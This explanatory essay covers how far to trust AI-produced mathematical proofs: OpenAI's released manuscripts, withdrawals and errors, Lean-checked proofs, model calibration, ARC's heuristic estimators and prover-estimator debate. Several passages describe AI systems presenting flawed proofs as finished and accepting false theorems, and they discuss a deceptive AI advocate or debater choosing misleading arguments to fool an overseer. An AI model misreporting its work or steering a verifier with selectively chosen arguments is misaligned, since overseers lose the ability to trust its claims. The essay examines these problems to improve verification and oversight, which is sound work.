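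## Mathematical claims made by AI systems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an AI model it had not released. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, describes work on 372 groups of related problems, some of which had been open for decades. A computer had checked the proofs of some results. For the others, readers had little evidence besides the model's own text. Anyone who wants to build on such a result needs reasons to believe it, and the available reasons differ greatly in strength and in how much work they take to check.

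### What OpenAI released

OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most of the results came from one fixed procedure and used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 "families", each with a main result and sometimes further consequences or alternative proofs.

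Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. If each family counts as one main result, that is about 156 of the 372. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, quotes the repository's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

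On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, repairing a proof in some and correcting a statement in others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* adds that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, and that a company representative said about half the results had been released without full verification. None of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

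Reports conflict on whether anyone outside OpenAI had approved the results. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed them, but International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group had not endorsed them. OpenAI consulted the group about how to publish, a much smaller task than checking 722 papers.

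### What mathematicians have confirmed and refuted

Most of the errors found so far have been in proofs and have not overturned the conclusions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI tool for refereeing papers, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, including one on the Kakeya conjecture in four dimensions. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions still held after revision.

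The result that outside experts have examined most closely concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which states that every nontrivial zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part exactly 1/2. This function governs how the primes are distributed. One OpenAI manuscript claims that no zero has a real part above 7/8, and another argues separately for the weaker bound of 11/12. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes this result as the exception among recent AI proofs because human experts have unpacked it. The mathematician Alexander Dunn, whose earlier work the argument draws on, said on 22 October that he believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct. A week later, according to kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (2026), there was still no completed journal review of both manuscripts.

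On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's model Claude. If all the zeros have real part 1/2, none has a real part above 7/8, so both of OpenAI's conclusions are true, though this doesn't show that either manuscript's argument works. The proof also makes Cramér's theorem about typical errors in the count of primes unconditional.

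Other results have a checked proof that hardly anyone understands. The Unique Games Conjecture, if true, implies that for many optimization problems even a slightly better approximate solution is hard to find. OpenAI's proof has a Lean certificate, but the day after the release Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof of this conjecture for many years, but she found OpenAI's paper impossible to read without help from an AI.

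### What a checked proof leaves open

Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines long, and he released it before he had mastered all the mathematics around it, but the Lean community certified it in about a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers ran several independent proof checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The volunteers worked from an inert export of the files, in case the original code was malicious. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs.

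A checker establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but somebody still has to confirm that the statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. ASCII.jp's *Anthropicの数学者、AIとリーマン予想を証明か* reports that two independent tools compared the statement with the standard definition in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Readers also have to look for unproved assumptions, such as the estimates assumed without proof in the Lean file for OpenAI's prime-gap bound of 186.

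These checks take much less work than reading a proof. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results, each with a Lean certificate, in a 249-page document. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) notes that checking them means reading twelve formal statements instead. Writing the formal proof has also become quick. According to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026), on 16 October OpenAI's models disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain logical problems, and the company had a Lean version the next day.

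A Lean proof does not show that the paper released with it is correct. On 8 September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, as both a written proof and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two proofs do not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The theorem can therefore probably be trusted, but anyone who uses a step from the written proof may be relying on something nobody has checked.

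OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a mathematical object. It has released neither a written nor a formal proof. A committee of five physicists is holding back the 1,147-page argument until they are convinced that it is correct. For now, the public has only OpenAI's word and its record as reasons to believe the claim.

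### Four grounds for belief

| Ground | What it guarantees | What it takes to check |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof accepted by a checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms and any assumptions in the file | A computer run, and a careful reading of the statement, definitions and assumptions |
| Informal proof | Nothing until experts have checked it, and then strong but fallible support | Expert time, often months |
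| Heuristic argument | A best guess, given the structure that somebody has pointed out | Little work to follow the steps, but no natural end to the search for overlooked structure |
| Track record | A rate of success on claims like those counted | Settling enough past claims by other means, including the ones that failed |

An informal proof by an AI system can look finished and still be wrong, and further AI reviews may miss the error. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a case in which GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture in representation theory and Codex, another OpenAI system, reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found a second error that invalidated the proof. Agreement among reviewers from the same company is weaker evidence than it seems,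 because their mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

The October release shows why a track record is hard to interpret. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and published 372 families, or about 9%, choosing the results it considered significant. Judging how far to trust the model's next claim requires knowing what share of its *claimed* solutions were right. That share would be 74% if the model claimed 500 solutions and 372 were right, but it could be as low as 9% if the model claimed to solve all 4,000.

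thezvi argues that the model must be fairly reliable at verifying its work, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and few have surfaced. This has some force for the conclusions. It has less for the proofs, since OSVerify found a mistake in all eleven it is reported to have examined, and unreadable papers slow down the people looking for errors. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he expects more to appear.

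### How well AI systems judge what they have not proved

A system could also report how confident it is. If its probabilities were well calibrated, its opinion would be useful even without a proof.

The evidence from 2025 is discouraging. In "BrokenMath", Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and Martin Vechev altered theorems from recent competitions to make them plausible but false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5, the best model they tested, accepted the false statement 29% of the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better* reports an encouraging anecdote from that summer, in which an experimental OpenAI model gave "no answer" to the hardest problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad instead of inventing one.

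Much stronger models have appeared since, but there is still little evidence about their judgement. The mathematician Melissa Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the headline results of October 2026, and the model called it a serious hallucination. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), which relays her account, does not establish whether the model was right. The prompt behind most of the October results gave the model little reason to express doubt. According to thezvi, it included the words "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution."

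Training may encourage the same habit. Adam Kalai and three colleagues argued in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) that most tests reward guessing, because a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know". They proposed that tests state a confidence threshold and set the penalty for errors accordingly. With a threshold of 75%, a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses three, so answering raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

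That remedy requires known answers, which open problems lack. A proper test would be to record a model's probabilities for many open statements and wait for proofs or counterexamples. But the statements settled first would be a biased sample, probably easier than the rest.

Human experts have a mixed record on unproved statements too. Most had long assumed that the Riemann hypothesis was true. Researchers had also assumed that the exponential time hypothesis was true, but OpenAI now claims to have disproved it. In 2007, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked a question about building quantum operations with the help of a classical oracle, and the answer in the October release is the opposite of what most of their colleagues expected.

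### Arguments by AI systems and arguments about them

An AI system that cannot prove a conjecture could offer a heuristic argument for it, as number theorists do for twin primes. ARC, however, is mainly interested in arguments *about* AI systems, which would estimate quantities such as how often a network produces a catastrophic output. ARC has no theory of how a language model assesses a conjecture, and its work does not cover whether such assessments deserve trust.

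If anyone finds a good heuristic estimator, it could assess arguments that an AI system supplies. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) write that formal rules might help people verify reasoning about complex questions where they expect proof to be impossible. The estimator's user would then have to consider who chose the arguments.

If a proof checker accepts a formal proof, the statement follows from the axioms, even if the proof came from a system trying to deceive. Nothing the author left out can change that. A heuristic estimate, however, depends on all the relevant considerations that have been raised, so leaving one out can change the estimate even if each remaining step is valid.

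Christiano and colleagues compare an estimator to an interactive proof system, in which a powerful prover answers a weaker verifier's questions. Such systems guarantee that a false claim will almost always fail, whatever the prover does, but the prover may need exponential time to convince the verifier of a true one. An estimator would offer only very weak guarantees, but it would work with arguments that realistic provers can produce.

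### A true fact that makes the estimate worse

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the weakness with a sum A + B + C in which each term is either +1 or −1. With no other information, the estimate for each term is 0, so the estimate for the sum is also 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof, though correct, doubles the error from 1 to 2.

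The estimator worked correctly. Once A is known to be 1, the sum is −1 with probability 1/4, 1 with probability 1/2 and 3 with probability 1/4. The new estimate is worse only when the sum is −1, and the average squared error falls from 3 to 2. So revealing one of the three numbers at random makes the estimate worse a quarter of the time but improves it on average.

Someone who knows all three numbers and wants to mislead can do much better. Three quarters of the time, the numbers are not all equal, so one of them has the opposite sign to the sum, and revealing that one moves the estimate the wrong way. Christiano and colleagues expect that, in general, a person who searches for misleading arguments will usually find some. They devote an appendix to increasingly severe versions of the problem.

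The error is larger in a longer sum. Suppose 10,000 numbers are each +1 or −1, with exactly half +1, so they sum to 0. An advocate proves that 1,000 of them equal +1 and mentions no others. The estimate becomes 1,000, although the sum of 10,000 random ±1s is typically only about 100 away from 0.

A human reader would be suspicious of the advocate, because 1,000 numbers picked without regard to their values would almost never all be +1. The estimator can't make this inference because it receives only proofs about the numbers, with no information about how the advocate chose them. The advocate could also be less obvious and reveal 600 numbers equal to +1 and 400 equal to −1, which would still move the estimate to 200.

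One remedy is to choose the arguments before anyone knows their effect, for instance by requiring proofs for the first 1,000 numbers or for 1,000 picked by a public lottery. This works when the possible arguments can be listed in advance, but it would not help with a conjecture about primes, where the useful argument may be an observation that nobody could have listed.

ARC's "train and explain" plan avoids part of the problem. The developers' own algorithm would produce the explanation, so the network would not select the arguments about itself, but the developers would then have to trust that algorithm.

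### Opposing arguments and the last word

Another remedy is to let an opponent reply. If the opponent reveals 1,000 numbers equal to −1, the estimate returns to 0. If both sides continue until they have revealed all the numbers, the estimate ends at the true total. This remedy assumes that the opponent can find the missing facts and has time to present them.

Stopping early can give a misleading estimate even when both sides are equally skilled. Suppose 5,200 of the numbers are +1 and 4,800 are −1, so the total is 400. If the sides take turns revealing one number each, the estimate stays between 0 and 1 until the −1s run out after 9,600 revelations, and nothing before then shows that there are more +1s.

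Sometimes neither side ever runs out of facts that would change the estimate. Suppose an estimator is given the infinite sum 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which equals about 0.69, and treats the sign of each term as unknown until somebody proves it. The pattern here is obvious, but signs that followed a complicated rule could cause the same problem. An advocate who reveals the first 57 positive terms pushes the estimate above 3. An opponent can then bring it below 0 by revealing the first 228 negative terms. The positive terms sum to infinity and the negative terms to minus infinity, so either side can always reverse the result by revealing more terms.

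The estimator in this example gives the same estimate whatever the order of the arguments, as ARC requires, because only the set of revealed terms matters. However, the last speaker still decides what that set is. ARC's definition of soundness gives the last word to the supporter of a true statement, which suits the question of whether a good reply exists. A person listening to two AI systems does not know which one is defending the truth, and so cannot tell which should speak last under this definition.

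ARC's test for an estimator requires that misleading arguments not move it away from an answer that experts already accept. Christiano and colleagues justify this on the grounds that any argument that would change such an estimate a lot is probably spurious. The requirement doesn't cover a new claim by an AI system, because there is no accepted answer yet.

### Prover-estimator debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge. In later versions, a debater supports a complex claim by dividing it into simpler subclaims. The opponent picks one to challenge, and the debaters repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one small enough for the judge to check.

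Beth Barnes and Christiano described a serious weakness of this scheme in 2020. A dishonest debater can offer an argument with a flaw that neither side can locate. Suppose the debater claims that RSA-2048, the 617-digit number from the previous section, has no factor between 2 and its square root, and divides that range into 1,000 blocks. Fast tests show that the number is not prime, so the claim is false. But an honest opponent cannot say which block contains the factor without doing much of the work of factoring the number, and so loses the debate.

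Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a way round this in "Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" (2025):

1. The *prover* divides a claim into subclaims.
2. The *estimator*, here an AI system and not ARC's formal program, gives each subclaim a probability.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that subclaim, until the judge can check one directly.

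The estimator can now assign each of the 1,000 blocks a 99.9% chance of containing no factor, instead of having to find the flaw. A prover who cannot factor the number cannot tell which of those probabilities to dispute.

The probability of the whole claim must then be estimated from the probabilities of the subclaims, and for this argument the estimate is unreliable. Multiplying 99.9% by itself 1,000 times gives 37%, while doing the same with 99% gives 0.004%. If neither debater can tell 99% from 99.9%, the debate cannot settle the claim.

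Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras require the honest debater's argument to be *stable*, roughly meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims change the conclusion only slightly. A claim that at least half of 1,000 unrelated subclaims are true is stable if each is about 70% likely, because lowering them all to 69% barely changes the claim's probability. They prove that, under this kind of condition, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as a dishonest opponent uses.

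The condition excludes many ordinary arguments. A proof with 1,000 steps fails if any one step fails, so it is stable only when the debaters can estimate each step with an error well below one in a thousand. Mathematicians can give such a proof to a formal checker instead. Debate would be more useful for claims with several overlapping lines of support, if the prover can find them and the judge can settle the smallest subclaims correctly. The theorem also assumes that the debaters play well, and no one has yet shown that training would produce such debaters.
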